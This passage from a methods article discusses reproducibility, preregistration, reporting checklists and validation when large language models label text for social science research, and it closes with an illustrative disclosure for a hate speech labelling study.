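Companies regularly retire commercial models. Many of the studies described above used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from its chat interface in 2025, restored, and removed again in 2026. A team can train new people to apply an old codebook, but outsiders can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn.

Archiving every machine label and raw answer solves part of this problem, because a reader can then recompute the estimates, redo the correction and have people relabel disputed posts. Labeling new posts or testing a different codebook would still require a working model.

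An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is the obvious backup. SILICON tested this option after trying to reduce other sources of error. For six of its nine tasks, research assistants labelled texts, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the codebook until they agreed on a new sample. GPT-4o's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with these codebooks than with codebooks written in one go. Part of that gain arose because the same assistants had used the rewritten codebook to produce the reference labels.

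The researchers then asked whether an open-weight model could replace the best commercial one. Commercial models did best on five of these six tasks. On each of those five, at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference from the best commercial model in how often its labels matched people's. On the sixth, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did best.

However, failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. Suppose a team compares a commercial model with a backup on 200 texts. Only the commercial model is right on 26 texts and only the backup on 14, so the backup is 6 percentage points less accurate, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06). On one of the study's five tasks, sorting customers' messages by intent, the best commercial model had a kappa of 0.43 and the best open-weight model only 0.25. The five tasks also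 don't include toxicity, the task closest to hate speech. On toxicity, GPT-4o scored 0.47 and the best open-weight model 0.39. These models are now old, so the gaps may have changed.

The hate speech team would learn more by checking whether the backup has similar error rates on immigration and sport, and whether it leads to the same corrected estimates, than by measuring its overall accuracy.

Using an open-weight model doesn't guarantee identical labels when the task is repeated. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models classify sentences from British manifestos 100 times each through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time.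 On the researchers' own hardware, all the labels were the same every time.

A sentence that gets its usual label 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting it 100 times in a row, so the 26% doesn't mean most individual labels were unstable. But it does mean a team should report which company hosted the model. Higton and colleagues found that for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within a single host, so they also recommend keeping the raw responses.

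The team should also store its own copy of the model. Hugging Face, a popular site for downloading open-weight models, has no preservation policy, according to *Reproducibility in an AI World*, a set of slides on research archiving. The slides recommend preserving the data a model produced and, if the team has trained it further, the model itself. The SILICON study, by contrast, describes open-weight models as permanently accessible.

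### Registering the set-up in advance

In many fields, researchers register their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data, so that they can't change them to suit the results. This works less well for machine labels because researchers can secretly run the model first and register whichever prompt gave the result they wanted.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that a team develop its method on current models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The registration has to define which future models are suitable, in terms clear enough for an outsider to apply. It also fixes the prompt, the settings, how the team treats unreadable answers, and how many of them would make it move on to the next model.

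They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 set-ups on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, as AI-generated or not. In the other, models chose which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories on, when the second day was no more likely to be the lower one. A set-up that produced a false effect with one model failed to produce it with the next 73.9% of the time on the reviews and 72.7% on the diets.

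The diet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. Random guessing would reach 53% about three times in ten, and a second round of guessing would then fall short of it about seven times in ten. Much of the apparent protection could therefore come from chance results failing to repeat. The review result is less affected by this problem, because any review labelled as AI-generated was an error.

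Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered their experiment in March 2026, and the first suitable model released afterwards was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect with the previous model did not produce one with Grok 4.20.

The method makes it harder to choose a convenient result, but it doesn't remove biases that successive models share, so the hate speech team would still need to measure the new model's errors and correct for them. The team could reuse the human labels from its final check to do this.

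### What guidelines and journals require

The most detailed recent checklist for social scientists is *GUIDE-LLM*, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in July 2026 in *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science*. It has 14 core items and 8 optional ones. The American Journal of Political Science's *AI Accountability and Transparency Policy for Authors* and the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, both updated the same year, are much less specific about labels.

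| | *GUIDE-LLM* | American Journal of Political Science | American Economic Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Core item | "When available" | Software versions only |
| Full prompt | Core item | Not required | Only as part of the code |
| Unusable answers | Core item | Not required | Only as part of the code |
| Human checks of the labels | Core item, including agreement | Degree of human oversight | Not required |
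| Archived labels | Not a separate item | Not required | Required unless others can reproduce them |
| Comparison with other models | Optional | Not required | Not required |
| Bias across groups | Optional | Not required | Not required |

None of the three requires a test for value bias. The closest is the optional item in *GUIDE-LLM* on whether the model might behave differently across groups, languages or contexts in ways that affect the conclusions. It suggests comparing subgroups but doesn't mention political or moral leanings. A core item covers researchers' financial and other ties to AI companies, so a paper that follows *GUIDE-LLM* may report those ties but not the model's leanings.

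The political science journal can reject a paper for failing to disclose AI use, but authors could satisfy its rules without reporting any error rates. The economists' policy is better for repeatability. It would generally require authors to deposit the labels if their study depends on a commercial model that may disappear, because others may be unable to reproduce them.

Other fields have similar rules. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for medical studies, researchers should report the labelling instructions and the annotators' background, or "the characteristics of any models involved in labeling", as quoted in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025). The completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) includes the number of annotators and the agreement among assessors. *Guidelines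 for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to disclose which model they used, how and where. For language technology conferences, ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers would appear with their authors' completed checklists, which cover how they annotated their data.

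*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) recommends reporting human annotators' political orientation, among other traits, for subjective tasks. For machine annotators, it recommends reporting the version, prompts, settings and validation, but nothing equivalent to political orientation. A team could add an equivalent by reporting how often the model's labels match those of liberal annotators and those of conservative annotators when the two groups disagree.

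### Reading a validation statement

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to classify research ideas from 11,683 published papers and from nine language models. GPT-5.4-mini labelled 12.1% of the human ideas as attempts to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas.

Two of the researchers checked the labels on a sample of 150 items. Their average kappa with the model was 0.84 for the kind of research gap, 0.81 for the kind of method and 0.93 for a set of quality scores. The paper also includes the category definitions and the annotation prompt. Readers can see which model did the labelling, what it had to do, who checked it and on how many items, which is more than many studies report.

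According to an appendix, the two researchers saw the model's labels and judged whether they were acceptable. This probably raised the kappas, since people tend to adopt a model's suggestions, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found. Suppose a person working alone would have labeled 30 of the 150 ideas differently from the model, but accepts the model's label for half of these after seeing it. Kappa would rise from 0.77 to 0.88 if the seven categories were equally common.

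The researchers had also used the same 150 papers to refine the categories, so the check doesn't show how well the categories work on new papers. The paper doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed with each other, or give separate error rates for human and machine ideas. The missing error rates matter more because the main finding is a difference between human and machine ideas. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the nine models compared, and the paper reports no check with an annotator from another developer.

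The main finding probably holds despite these problems. To create the whole gap between humans and even the model with the lowest share, GPT-5.4-mini would have to mislabel about 40% of that model's other ideas as connecting separate lines of research, while making no such errors on human ideas. Small differences between the models are less certain. Chen and colleagues could settle much of this by having people label a few hundred fresh ideas without seeing the machine labels or knowing who wrote the ideas, and reporting the machine's errors for each source.

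### A disclosure for the hate speech study

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises against machine labels for concepts whose meaning experts genuinely dispute. Hate speech may be such a concept, but a team can still estimate how many posts break a stated set of rules. It should then name the rules that others would dispute and show how much the result depends on them. With invented figures that fit the earlier examples, the hate speech team's disclosure might read:

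> We used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label 10,000 posts about immigration and 10,000 about sport as hateful or harmless on 16–18 November 2026. Our archive contains the version ID, settings, codebook, prompts and raw answers. We tried four prompts on 200 other posts and chose one before comparing the topics. The model refused to label 60 posts, so people labelled them. Three Americans, two liberal and one conservative, labelled 500 random posts per topic without seeing the machine labels (alpha 0.68 for immigration, 0.81 for sport). Compared with their majority labels, the model missed 20 of 100 hateful posts on each topic. It wrongly marked as hateful 60 of 400 harmless posts about immigration and 20 of 400 about sport. By its labels, 28% of immigration posts and 20% of sport posts were hateful. After we corrected them with design-based supervised learning, both estimates were 20% (95% interval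 for the gap: −4 to 4 points). With Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from another developer, the corrected gap was 1 point. Our result depends on disputed judgments. We counted immigration status as national origin and exempted arguments for stricter border rules, but treated calls to expel immigrants, such as "Send them all back", as attacks. Our conservative annotator considered many of these calls to be policy arguments. On that reading, 35 of the 100 hateful immigration posts in our human sample would be harmless, and the immigration estimate would fall to about 13%, well below the figure for sport.
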